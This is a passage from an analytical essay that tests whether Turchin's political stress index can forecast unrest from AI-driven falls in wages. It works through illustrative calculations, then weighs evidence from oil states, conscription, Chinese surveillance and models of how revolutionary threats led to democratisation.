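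The inputs to Ψ include pay but not unemployment. Hourly wages rose by 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent. The relative wage therefore fell by about 0.7 per cent if GDP per person only kept pace with prices, or by about 2.6 per cent if GDP per person grew by 2 per cent in real terms. In Turchin's wage model, a shrinking labour force should push pay up, but only after about five years, so a one-year fall in the relative wage does not contradict the model.

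In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman points out that workers' share of national income was falling rapidly before the AI boom, and he expects AI to speed up the decline even if it replaces few workers. Companies are investing so much in data centres that less money is left for housing and factories, and data centres employ very few people for what they cost. He therefore predicts slower wage growth, or possibly falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment.

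This argument is about where investment goes, and the November figures only partly support it. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs, helped by AI investment, and construction companies added 8,000. If Krugman is right, some of the pressure on wages could ease when the building boom ends, which would make today's pressure a poor guide to a ten-year trend.

Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a labour force of roughly 170 million. An earlier Fortune article (2026) on the economist Daron Acemoglu put the figure for 2025 at more than 50,000, or about 4 per cent of that year's 1.2 million layoffs.

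These counts could be too high or too low. An executive may describe ordinary cost-cutting as a move to AI because it sounds better to investors. A firm that uses AI instead of hiring graduates lays nobody off, so it does not appear in the count.

### Recent graduates

Graduates' job prospects have worsened, but the decline began before AI could have caused it. Unemployment among recent graduates is 5.2 per cent in the latest New York Fed figures, reported in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). The proportion working in jobs that do not usually require a degree, 42.5 per cent, is a closer measure of what Turchin means by frustrated aspirants.

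New graduates used to have lower unemployment than the average worker. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) compares the two groups' unemployment rates since 1990 and finds that graduates lost this advantage in early 2019, before the pandemic and more than three years before ChatGPT. By June 2026 the gap between the two rates was the widest on record. AI may have widened the gap, but something else must have caused graduates to lose their advantage.

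The most direct test so far is Fairlie and Wu's (2026) *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They studied June to August 2026 because unemployment among new graduates is especially high in summer, and because AI use at work might have become common enough by then to have a visible effect. They used the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Unemployment among recent graduates had not jumped compared with earlier summers, and had not risen significantly relative to either group.

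Fairlie and Wu then added people who said they wanted a job but whom the official unemployment rate leaves out. This raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but the rate still showed no significant increase in 2026. They did find some evidence that unemployment was higher where more of the work could be done remotely. That might be an early sign of AI's effect, since software can most easily take over work done entirely on a computer, but employers could also be moving remote jobs abroad. Surveys include few recent graduates, so Fairlie and Wu could easily have missed a small effect, though probably not a large one.

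Other evidence is mixed. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, reports tentative signs in American payroll data that hiring of young people has slowed in occupations exposed to AI, but studies from Denmark and Australia find little evidence that AI is responsible. He also describes an experiment in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by 15 per cent on average and by about 30 per cent for the least experienced. In another, access to AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers.

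If that result holds in ordinary workplaces, employers will have less reason to pay extra for a degree. Pay might then become more equal while graduates' careers get worse. The relative wage in Turchin's formula could even rise, lowering the estimate of instability, even though the graduates he worries about would have lost their advantage.

Many recent graduates blame AI for their trouble finding work, while economists are unsure whether AI is the cause (Gaines, 2026, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*). For a theory of revolt, the graduates' belief may matter more than whether it is correct, because people organise against what they think has harmed them.

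Law graduates have not yet suffered the collapse that Turchin predicted in 2023. The National Association for Law Placement, whose salary data he used, reports that more than nine in ten of the class of 2024 had jobs about ten months after graduating, though some of those jobs did not require a law degree. The association will not have comparable figures for the class of 2026 until 2027, and Turchin's forecast covers about a decade, so it could still come true.

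### Wealth, debt and trust

The largest fortunes have grown enormously. *How long can democracy withstand the assault of AI?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a New York Times essay by Jennifer Harris, whom the economist Gabriel Zucman told that 19 households had gained $1.8 trillion in two years. The figure is second-hand, and gains in share prices can disappear quickly. Nineteen households are also too few to affect e, the elite's share of the population.

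A broader group is more useful for estimating e. *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), by the economist Branko Milanović and the historian Nils Gilman, describes Americans who are in the top tenth for income from work, income from capital and total income. They call this class "homoploutic", meaning equally rich from work and capital. It makes up about 3 per cent of the American population, compared with less than 1 per cent in Mexico, and its share has risen steadily since the early 1980s. Turchin's calculated elite also starts to grow around 1980, so two different methods give similar timing.

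But Turchin doesn't expect these people to rebel. Milanović and Gilman calculate that members of this class receive about $20,500 a person each year from capital alone, or more than $80,000 for a family of four. Someone in this class who loses a job to AI can live on investments for a while. A young lawyer with $160,000 of student debt usually isn't in the class and couldn't do the same. Milanović and Gilman think AI is about to test this arrangement by changing the relationship between capital and labour. Their figures show who has protection against that change, but not how many people AI will push out.

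Milanović is gloomier in his own blog post, *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*. He imagines four classes: people no one will employ, poorly paid service workers who fear joining them, the homoploutic class, and perhaps thousands of extraordinarily rich owners. He expects political trouble if the first group reaches 15 or 20 per cent of the labour force, even if the state pays its members enough to live on. Some of the very rich might lead the discontented against their own rivals, as ambitious men did in the late Roman Republic. He also expects AI to ruin some owners of older businesses, who could become discontented too. He presents this as a sketch and says nobody can yet predict AI's effects on employment.

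The remaining inputs concern the state. Gross federal debt was a little over 120 per cent of GDP in 2025. That September, the Pew Research Center found that 17 per cent of Americans trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. Both were already close to these levels before most companies began using generative AI, so AI does not explain them.

Together, the present inputs would give a high Ψ with or without AI. Public opinion may already be responding to some of them. Monroe (2026) suggests in *The U.S. public is angry about economic conditions* that middle-class Americans who feel they are falling behind may be right, because they are falling further behind the top.

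### Halving the relative wage in ten years

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose AI halves the relative wage (w) over ten years, in a straight line from 1 to 0.5. Half the population works throughout (λ = 0.5), the elite does not grow when w is 1 (w0 = 1), and the elite starts as 2 per cent of the population (e = 0.02). Urbanization, the youth share, government posts per person and the state term stay the same.

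This is much faster than the present decline. Even at 2.6 per cent a year, the relative wage would take about 26 years to halve. It could halve in ten years if real wages stayed flat while GDP per person doubled, which requires growth of about 7 per cent a year, or if GDP per person stayed flat while real wages halved. If the state term is constant, Ψ rises equally in both cases, although workers' purchasing power is unchanged in the first and halved in the second.

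The calculation has three steps. The wage after t years is

w = 1 − 0.05t

Each year the elite's share grows by μ0 × (1 − w)/w. Adding this up over the ten years gives

(ln 2 / 0.05) − 10 = 13.86 − 10 = 3.86

so e rises by 3.86 × μ0. The last step is to compare the components at the end with those at the start. The mass term doubles, because it contains 1/w. The elite's share of GDP, 1 − λw, grows from 0.5 to 0.75, or by a factor of 1.5, which makes each member richer and so reduces competition. Ψ therefore multiplies by

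2 × (final e / 0.02)² / 1.5

The result depends almost entirely on μ0, the speed at which low wages add people to the elite.

| μ0 | Rise in e | Final e | Ψ (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.386 | 40.6% | 550 |
| 0.004 | 0.015 | 3.5% | 4.2 |
| 0.002 | 0.008 | 2.8% | 2.6 |
| 0.001 (0.1 percentage points a year) | 0.004 | 2.4% | 1.9 |

Turchin published both 0.1 and 0.002, but 0.1 is meant for an elite index that starts at 1. With that index, it multiplies political stress by 2.6, the same result that 0.002 gives here. Using 0.1 in this calculation would be a units error, as with the Polish index. It would imply that AI will multiply political stress by 550 and would put two-fifths of Americans in the elite. A value of 0.004 makes the elite in this calculation respond as strongly as the one in Turchin's model of the northern states before the Civil War.

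Turchin correctly wrote that μ0 affects only how far the elite's share rises and falls, not when. But the size of the rise is most of what matters for a warning about AI.

With μ0 at 0.002, most of the increase in Ψ comes in the second half of the decade.

| Year | w | e | Mass term | Elite term | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 2.15% | 1.33 | 0.93 | 1.23 |
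| 10 | 0.50 | 2.77% | 2.00 | 1.28 | 2.56 |

After five years, the relative wage has fallen by a quarter, but the elite term is lower than at the start because the extra profits have grown faster than the number of people sharing them. Ψ has risen by only 23 per cent, so anyone watching it might think the danger is modest.

A faster collapse in pay produces an even smaller rise in Ψ. If w fell to 0.5 in five years instead of ten, the elite would have less time to grow and Ψ would end at 1.9. If the fall took twenty years, Ψ would end at 4.2. The equations therefore imply that a society would absorb the same loss of pay more easily in a quarter of the time, which is hard to believe. Turchin built the model for changes that take decades, which gave people time to adjust.

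The final Ψ also depends on smaller choices. Setting w0 at 0.9 instead of 1 changes it to 2.1, and setting w0 at 1.1 changes it to 3.1. Using Milanović and Gilman's definition of the elite, with 3 per cent as the starting value, also gives a final Ψ of 2.1. If a fifth of workers also lost their jobs for good, as in Milanović's darker sketch, λ would fall to 0.4 and Ψ would end at 2.4. This is slightly lower than without the job losses because the formula counts the workers' lost pay as elite income.

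### Adding debt and taxes

The state term could cancel most of the increase in Ψ or add to it. Suppose the relative wage halves because AI doubles GDP per person, while the population stays stable and the government neither borrows nor repays anything. Debt then falls from 120 to 60 per cent of GDP, and Ψ ends at 1.3 instead of 2.6.

But governments take much of their revenue from wages. Suppose the government collects 30 per cent of wages and 10 per cent of all other income. Its revenue falls from 20 per cent of GDP at the start, when workers receive half of GDP, to 15 per cent when they receive a quarter. If spending stays at 20 per cent of GDP, the government has to borrow more every year.

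If GDP did not grow, this borrowing would raise the debt from 120 to about 145 per cent of GDP, and Ψ would end at about 3.1. If GDP doubled, the same tax rates would leave the debt at about 80 per cent of GDP and Ψ at 1.7. Taxing the profits of AI companies more heavily could reduce both further.

Distrust has less room to rise. About four-fifths of Americans already distrust the government by Turchin's measure, so even if everyone came to distrust it, Ψ would rise by only about a quarter. A large recovery of trust could lower Ψ by much more than that. Benefits paid from AI profits might produce such a recovery without giving recipients any more say in how the country is run.

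### When pay approaches zero

The index Ψ grows without limit as the relative wage w falls toward zero, where the formula divides by zero. Even with the elite held at 2 per cent of the population, Ψ reaches 5.3 times its starting value when w is 0.1, about 50 times when w is 0.01, and about 500 times when w is 0.001.

Yet wages would be near zero in the world that Kulveit and colleagues, and Drago and Laine, fear, where human work has lost its value and people have lost the influence that came with it. Under the formula, popular anger is most dangerous to a government when wages are near zero, which is also when these writers think the government could most easily ignore it.

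The problem is that pay can be low for different reasons. American slaves received little more than subsistence, but their labour was extremely valuable and their owners depended on it. Workers replaced by AI would earn little because nobody needed them. Both groups have a low w, so the formula gives them the same power to disrupt.

In his 2023 essay on AI, Turchin cites research finding that workers' loss of power since the 1970s did more to hold down their wages than supply and demand did. If so, a low relative wage is some evidence of workers' weakness as well as their anger, but Ψ uses it only to measure anger.

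A simple way to see how much this matters is to multiply the mass term by labour's share of output, λw, raised to a power k:

adjusted mass term = MMP × (λw)^k

The exponent k sets how strongly people's influence depends on their work. It is invented here for illustration, and nobody has estimated it. When k is 0, the formula is Turchin's. When k is 1, influence falls in proportion to labour's share and exactly cancels the growth in anger. When k is 2, influence falls faster than anger grows.

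| k | Mass term when w halves | Ψ after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 2 | 2.6 |
| 1 | × 1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | × 0.5 | 0.64 |

So the same fall in wages could more than double the index or cut it by over a third. The index rises if k is below about 1.36 and falls if k is above it, and no data exist to determine which would apply to a real society. As w approaches zero, the mass term grows without limit if k is below 1 and shrinks to zero if k is above 1.

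Labour's share is also only a rough measure of popular leverage. People who earn nothing can still influence a government as voters or soldiers, and a small group of workers who maintain the power grid could have leverage far out of proportion to their pay. To estimate k, researchers would need cases in which pay fell by the same amount but employers' need for workers fell by different amounts.

### Signs of misuse

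An AI forecast based on Ψ is suspect if it reports an absolute value instead of a change since a stated year. The scale on Turchin's chart of modern America goes up to 40, but multiplying every value by ten would not change his finding.

A forecast that uses only one set of parameters is another bad sign. With the state term constant, modest changes to μ0, w0 and the definition of the elite produced results between 1.9 and 4.2, and one error in units produced 550. A forecaster should publish the whole range, explain the units of μ0, and say what happens if people's leverage falls along with their pay. If Ψ rises under some reasonable assumptions and falls under others, the model is inconclusive.

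A forecast based on Ψ is least reliable when it gives a date. In the run above, Ψ reaches 2.6 in the tenth year because the scenario specifies a ten-year fall in wages, and a different assumption would change the year. To name the year of a revolution, a forecaster would also need to know the level of Ψ at which revolutions start, which structural-demographic theory does not provide.

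## Testing whether unrest still gives people influence

A high Ψ endangers a government only if angry people have enough leverage to harm it. Structural-demographic theory assumes they do, which was reasonable while rulers depended on many workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI could end that dependence without making people less angry.

### The wage equation without work

Turchin's wage equation, unlike Ψ, has a term for power. Turchin writes the real wage, W, as

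W = a × (G/N)^α × (D/S)^β × C^γ

G/N is GDP per person, and D/S is the demand for labour divided by its supply. C covers all non-market influences on pay, including force, political power and ideas about what workers deserve. The exponents set how strongly each factor affects pay, and a is a constant. He then simplifies the equation for particular kinds of economy.

| Economy | Equation | What decides pay |
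|---|---|---|
| Pure market, such as the nineteenth-century United States | W = a × (G/N)^α × (D/S)^β | Growth and the balance of labour supply and demand |
| Command economy, such as the Soviet Union | W = (G/N) × C | The share of GDP that planners allot to consumption |
| Slavery | W = C | What owners choose to spend on their slaves |

Under full automation, D, the demand for human labour, falls to zero. In the market equation, W then falls to zero too, however rich the country becomes. W is also zero in the full equation, whatever the value of C, because the equation multiplies its terms. That is right for wages, but people might still live on benefits or dividends. If W stands for everything an ordinary person consumes, which is how Turchin uses it for slaves, D/S no longer matters and one of the other two equations applies. People then get either a share of a growing economy or a fixed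 allowance, and in both cases C determines how much.

Owners needed their slaves' work, which kept C above a minimum that full automation would remove. Turchin notes that owners might even spend more when slaves were scarce. Citizens have votes and legal rights that slaves lacked, so C could be far higher for them. But the equation takes C as given. If workers won their political power partly because employers needed them, a fall in D would eventually lower C too.

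C would have to offset a large fall in the relative wage even before automation is complete. If β is 0.5, as in Turchin's model of the northern states, a 99 per cent fall in the demand for labour cuts the relative wage by 90 per cent. To offset this, C^γ would have to rise tenfold just as workers were losing their bargaining power.

Turchin himself treats power as decisive in his essay on AI, where he borrows the economist Wassily Leontief's comparison of workers with horses. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, a 2015 essay by Brynjolfsson and McAfee, reports that the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as railways and the telegraph spread. Engines then replaced most of them, and Turchin remarks that "no horses rebelled on the way to the glue factory". An index of horse distress that used feed in place of wages would have risen during this decline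 as GDP per person grew, and it would have wrongly predicted an uprising.

In 1900, farms and cities could not run without horses, yet horses had no power. A group has leverage only if others need its work and it can withhold that work. Unlike horses, people can withhold their work. But the comparison still implies that the same loss of work can lead to a revolution or to nothing, depending on how much power the group has, and Ψ has no term for power.

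Turchin places American workers without degrees somewhere in between. The share of men aged 25 to 54 in the labour force has fallen by nearly 10 per cent since the late 1960s, and the pay of men without degrees has stagnated. He writes that these workers did not accept this meekly, but without organised leaders they could do little more than vote for populists such as Donald Trump. By his account, then, decades of growing distress before generative AI arrived had led to protest votes but no revolution.

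### Strikes and protests by people without jobs

A strike works by costing an employer more than a concession would. Suppose a company's workers want a raise worth $26 million a year, and a ten-week strike would cost the company $80 million, about three years of the raise. Then AI replaces all but one in forty workers. If those who remain can still stop a fortieth of the output, a ten-week strike costs $2 million and their raise costs $650,000 a year. The strike still costs about three years of the raise, so the remaining workers have as much bargaining power as before, but the workers AI replaced have none because they have no work to stop.

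So the people in greatest distress would have the least labor to withhold. Those who still have jobs might strike on their behalf, but they would be risking good jobs for people they no longer work with. If AI could also fill in for them during a strike, they would lose their leverage too. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to weaken for this reason, and boycotts to weaken because people with little income have little spending to withdraw.

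People without jobs can still protest, and may be more willing to, because they have time and lose no wages by doing so. Turchin's link between falling incomes and popular anger could therefore still hold after automation, but it is uncertain what that anger would achieve.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee give the Greek protests against austerity as evidence that people, unlike horses, can revolt. But Greece also shows that revolt can fail. In July 2015, 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected the terms that foreign creditors had proposed, and about a week later their government accepted a similar programme because it needed the creditors' money.

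Angry people can also sabotage infrastructure. A highly automated economy would depend on power lines and data centres, and a few saboteurs might frighten a government more than a large march. But this threat does not grow with the number of people in distress, so Ψ is a poor guide to it. Sabotage would also give the government a popular reason to spend more on policing.

### Graduates as organisers

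In Turchin's theory, educated people turn anger into a movement. In the AI essay, he says they "tend to acquire skills and social connections" that help them organise. He calls surplus graduates the main force behind the revolutions of 1848 and the Arab uprisings of 2011, but does not compare these cases with countries that had a similar surplus and stayed calm. Even if he is right about the past, AI could affect people's skills differently from their connections.

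The skills that counter-elites bring to a movement are easier to replace than the rest of what they contribute. A warehouse worker with a capable language model can already draft a leaflet, read a labour contract or plan a campaign without a lawyer's help. Popular movements might then be stronger, because they would need counter-elites less than Turchin thinks. But governments would have the same tools and more money to spend on them, and the companies that run the systems could refuse to help a movement or report it to the police.

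Connections are harder to copy, but people mostly make them at work. An official dismissed after twenty years still has friends in the ministry, while a graduate who was never hired there does not. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring juniors before they dismiss anyone else. If governments do the same, the most dangerous opponents would come from the first wave of dismissals, and later graduates would be just as frustrated but know fewer people in power.

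Rulers have also tended to give able critics government posts, partly because they needed able people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if governments manage to control them, would not build up their own power or oppose an order out of conviction, as human officials sometimes do. A government that can fill its offices with such systems has less reason to win over talented lawyers with jobs, but it would also leave more of them with a grievance. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

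### Governments that live on oil

Oil states provide the best available evidence on what happens when a government needs its taxpayers less. Political scientists call them rentier states because they are funded by rent from a resource instead of by their citizens' work. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and pay for the loyalty of the army and other important groups. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of this research, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

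Haber and Menaldo (2011) challenged that conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Oil states differ from other countries in many ways, and some of those differences might explain both their reliance on oil and their lack of democracy. Haber and Menaldo therefore collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time. They found that only eight of 53 countries that relied on natural resources became less democratic as their resource income rose. Nineteen became more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

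Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected to comparing a country with its own past, because a country that became more democratic with oil might have done so faster without it. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil moved further and faster, as shown by the yearly chance that a country became a democracy.

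| Period | Less than $100 of oil income per person | $100 or more | $500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, an autocracy without much oil would have a 56 per cent chance of becoming a democracy within 22 years, compared with 29 per cent for an oil producer and 15 per cent for a major one.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the nationalisations of the 1970s. Until then, a few Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. By one estimate they cite, governments' share rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. They admit that the data on nationalisation are too poor to prove this explanation. The size of the effect is also uncertain. A large rise in oil income (about $2,600 per person) lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out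 of 100 if they date the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they date it to 1984.

If this explanation is right, the political effect of AI income depends heavily on who collects it. When foreign companies kept the oil money, autocracies with oil became democracies as often as those without it. If a country's AI income goes to companies abroad, its government might still need its taxpayers, as the governments of oil producers did in the 1950s. A government that owned its AI industry or taxed it heavily would be more like that of a modern oil state.

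The evidence on oil is mostly about autocracies that stay autocratic. Andersen and Ross note that other studies found no average effect on countries that were already democracies. The evidence is therefore more relevant to whether AI would help the Chinese government stay in power than to whether Americans would lose the vote. But even the richest oil state needs people to serve as police, soldiers and officials. AI could replace some of them too, so its effect might be stronger than anything in the oil data.

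Ross also links petroleum to the outbreak of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries under certain conditions. A country can therefore have both a durable autocracy and a great deal of violence.

### Mass armies and the vote

Governments have also needed people to fight, and many historians think soldiers won the vote in return. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tested this with data on conscription since the Napoleonic Wars. If governments extend the vote to make conscription seem fair, the effect on voting rights should be strongest during a war, when conscripts are risking their lives. If governments extend it because they fear the armed men they have trained, the effect should be strongest just after a war, when the soldiers come home, and conscription should also lead to other democratic reforms.

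The results favour the first explanation. Conscription made governments more likely to give more men the vote, but only in wartime. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and other democratic reforms, and conscript armies did not protect democracies from coups. But the evidence is thin, because their data contain only 47 extensions of the vote in 1,371 country-years, and only some of those extensions happened during a war.

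Other research has found that fear of revolution did matter. Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied European countries from 1820 to 1938 and used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to estimate how threatened a government felt. Governments were more likely to extend the vote when the threat was greater. This is good evidence that unrest, even in a neighbouring country, once gave people influence, but those rulers depended on workers and soldiers and had no automated surveillance.

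The need for soldiers has already shrunk once. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, an army of millions would have starved, because it had to live off the land it marched through. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when railways first played a major part in a war, and sometimes reached a tenth of the population. They shrank after about 1970, as guided weapons let states strike from a distance with fewer people. The evidence that railways enlarged armies is stronger than the evidence that missiles shrank them, because a country that had already decided on a smaller army might have bought missiles to replace the men.

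No large Western democracy started to withdraw the vote as mass armies disappeared after 1970, so the vote did not depend on those armies. Rights can therefore outlast the need that helped to create them, which is one of the better reasons for optimism about AI. But these governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, so citizens lost only one kind of leverage, whereas AI might remove several at once.

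### Surveillance and repression

Repression used to require many people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, one for every 180 inhabitants. The government still fell, in part because the security forces stood aside when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig that October. Officers may refuse an order, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that a ruler who badly mistreats the communities officers come from may also lose the officers' loyalty. Automated forces would weaken both limits on repression.

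The best evidence on AI comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition technology. ScienceBlog reports that the data included 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts. After unrest, local authorities bought more facial recognition, and areas that bought more had less unrest later. The pattern remained when the researchers accounted for the possibility that richer areas spent more on technology. Beraja told MIT News that the technology seems "effective in chilling unrest".

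This is the most troubling of these findings for structural-demographic theory, which treats unrest as a danger to the state. In Beraja and colleagues' data, unrest led the state to buy tools that made further protest less likely, so protesters may have ended up with less influence than before.

The fall in unrest may have been smaller than it appears, because the data come from news reports and a local government that buys cameras may also censor more. The result may also not generalise. The police who act on the images are still human, and in November 2022, after the study period, protests against Covid restrictions spread to many Chinese cities despite the cameras. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though the protests may not have been decisive, because the cost to the economy and the spread of the virus were also pushing it to do so.

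### Influence without labour

Some groups already have political influence that does not depend on their work. Retired people neither work nor fight, yet few democratic governments dare to cut their pensions. Women won the vote even though armies rarely conscripted them, and Ingesson and colleagues found, as they expected, no effect of conscription on women's suffrage. Both examples are limited, because economies relied on women's work and pensioners have working children who expect pensions of their own. But they show that people's political influence does not come only from their usefulness to employers or armies.

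Brynjolfsson and McAfee make the fullest case that people could keep their influence. They doubt that demand for human work will reach zero, because people want other people as teachers, coaches, therapists and performers. This demand would keep D above zero in Turchin's equation and give some people an income. It would give them less political leverage, since a strike by coaches, for example, would not bring down a government.

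Their stronger argument is that people can own capital and vote. Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into a fund that pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014. Alaskans approved the fund by two to one. A similar fund could spread the income from AI. But few people could rely on what they own now, because the poorest half of a country's population usually holds little more than 5 per cent of its wealth. Ownership would protect most people only if voters first redistributed it, so this argument depends on the vote.

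The vote, in turn, depends on officials and courts to enforce the result. They do so partly out of habit and conviction, which might last a long time without any economic need for them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a less visible change: AI could draft and interpret so much law that ordinary people can no longer understand or use it. People would then keep the same rights on paper but have little ability to exercise them.

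Divisions among the powerful might protect people for longer. Owners of older businesses may want to restrain the AI companies, and politicians will still want to defeat each other. As long as they fight through elections, each side needs voters, whether or not those voters have jobs. Competition within the elite, a part of structural-demographic theory, could therefore work in ordinary people's favour by giving them allies. This protection would end if one faction controlled AI powerful enough to win without public support.

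### Whether unrest comes before the loss of leverage

Turchin built his equations for slow changes. He expects wages alone to take three to ten years to respond to a change in demand for labour, partly because union contracts typically run for about three years.

Older pressures such as public debt, distrust and a surplus of lawyers would still matter after the shock arrived. But a large enough shock can transform politics even if pressures haven't been building for decades. American unemployment rose from about 3 per cent to about 25 per cent between 1929 and 1933. Americans elected a reforming president, while in Germany, where unemployment was also very high, Hitler came to power. Both governments still needed workers once their economies recovered.

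What matters most about speed is whether people act while they still have leverage. Suppose the pressure on a government depends on the share of workers AI has displaced, u, and on the share the economy still needs:

pressure = u × (1 − u)

Few people are angry at the start, and few have any leverage at the end, so the pressure peaks when AI has displaced half of the workforce. It stays above 80 per cent of its peak while the displaced share is between about 28 and 72 per cent. If displacement proceeds steadily, that period lasts about thirteen years in a thirty-year transition, four and a half years in a ten-year one, and less than two years in a four-year one. The formula, like the leverage exponent k, is invented for illustration, and it leaves out votes and every other kind of influence that does not depend on work.

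During that period people could still win protections that might last, such as a constitutional right to a share of AI income. Jedlička criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technical progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. Unrest could interrupt that progress if it peaks in the middle of the process. A faster change leaves less time to organise, but it may produce more determined resistance. This is because people who lose their jobs in the same year can easily see what they have in common, and the government may not yet have automated its police. Past cases cannot show which effect would be stronger.

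The assumption that distressed people can threaten the state therefore has to be judged one link at a time.

| Link | With advanced AI | What would change this judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Falling incomes make people willing to protest | Holds | Displaced workers withdrawing from politics |
| Strikes force concessions | Weakens: holds only for workers whom employers still need | Strikes by remaining workers that win gains for displaced ones |
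| Graduates can organise a movement that rulers cannot match | Unknown | Comparisons of movements with and without educated leaders once AI is in wide use |
| Governments need taxpayers | Weakens if the government collects the income from AI | Autocracies with large AI revenues becoming democracies as often as others |
| Governments need soldiers | Weakens, as it has since about 1970 | Wars in which automated forces fail without mass armies |
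| Unrest weakens the state | May reverse where protest leads to better surveillance, as in China | Later Chinese data, or similar studies of democracies |
| Slow pressures determine when a crisis comes | Unknown if AI transforms work within a few years | Countries with different levels of Ψ facing the same sudden shock |
| Votes and law preserve influence without labour | Holds so far, though never tested without any need for human work | A democracy restricting the vote after AI income replaces taxes on wages |

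## Choosing a model for what the index leaves out

Turchin's index measures the pressure on a government, but not what angry people could do to that government or how few people control it. Other quantitative models include one of these factors, so they may suit the scenarios that the index handles badly. Most of these models are theoretical and untested on data. They can show what a scenario assumes, but not how likely it is.

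### Revolt as a threat

Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, describe a country run by a rich elite. The poor have no vote but can threaten a revolution, especially in a recession, when they have less to lose. Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simple version. The rich receive a share θ of all income. A revolution permanently destroys a share μ of the economy, and the poor divide up the rest. They gain from revolting if

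θ > μ

Suppose the rich receive 50 per cent of income and a revolution would destroy 45 per cent of the economy. The poor would go from 50 per cent to 55 by revolting, so their threat is credible. If AI raised the destruction to 55 per cent, a revolution would leave them with 45, and the rich could ignore them. Destruction might rise because the rich could switch off an automated economy, or because automated forces would do more damage. But AI could also increase the share of the rich. If that share reached 60 per cent, the poor would have 40 per cent without a revolution and 45 with one, so their threat would be credible again. The outcome depends on whether the percentage of the economy destroyed would exceed the percentage of income the rich receive.

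People can organise a revolution only at certain moments, so the elite may promise benefits during a crisis and stop paying them afterwards. Extending the vote is a more credible promise. The table applies Acemoglu's formulas to a country where the rich are a tenth of the population and receive half of all income. In this example, a revolution is possible in one year in twenty, people value next year's income 10 per cent less than this year's, and a tax rate of τ wastes τ²/2 of national income.

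| Share of the economy a revolution would destroy | What the elite do when people could revolt |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Nothing |
| 49–50% | Pay benefits until the danger passes |
| 46–49% | Sometimes extend the vote, with some risk of revolution |
| 41–46% | Extend the vote |
| Less than 41% | Face a revolution, because even the vote is not enough |

If AI raised the cost of revolt from 43 to 52 per cent, this elite would go from granting the vote to conceding nothing.

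The table leaves out repression. With these numbers, an elite that could repress a revolt would always do so rather than extend the vote, even if repression destroyed all of that year's income. The elite would need to use repression only one year in twenty, while voters would tax it every year. Acemoglu concludes that democracy emerges at intermediate levels of inequality, because the poor have little reason to revolt when inequality is low and the rich have too much to lose from democracy when it is high.

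The evidence for the basic idea is better than for most models of this kind. Aidt and Jensen's study of Europe supports it, and *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, found that credible threats of revolution also led to reform in Africa and, in 1832, in Britain. Some economists think elites extended the vote for other reasons, either because it reduced costly political favours or because they profited from a better-educated workforce. AI would remove the second motive too, if owners no longer needed educated workers.

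The model shares a weakness with Ψ. The basic version assumes that every revolution succeeds, so if the poor earn nothing (θ = 1), a revolution is worthwhile unless it would destroy the whole economy. The basic version also treats democracy as permanent, an assumption that Acemoglu and Robinson's 2001 article drops. In that article, redistribution gives the rich a reason to stage a coup, and very unequal countries may alternate between democracy and dictatorship.

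*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) presents a theory of why capitalism persists, in which the elite always concede just enough to prevent a revolution, so one never happens. Bismarck did something similar in the 1880s, when he introduced social insurance while banning the socialist party he was competing with. Calm can therefore mean either that a government fears its people or that it has nothing to fear from them. Government concessions are better evidence of people's leverage. If benefits and rights shrink while the streets stay calm, people have probably lost leverage.

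The theory fails when the elite cannot or will not concede. *Crisis without Collapse* gives Russia before 1917 and Germany in 1929–33 as examples. The theory predicts a change of regime in both cases, but not that Russia's new government would be communist and Germany's fascist.

### Keeping the vote but losing its effect

Acemoglu's slides include another model, from later work with Robinson, in which elites buy influence, for instance by lobbying. The power of the elite is φ times what its members spend in total. The power of the citizens varies at random, and democracy adds a fixed amount η to it. Whichever side has more power decides policy. If the elite has M members, each of them spends

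η / (φ × M)

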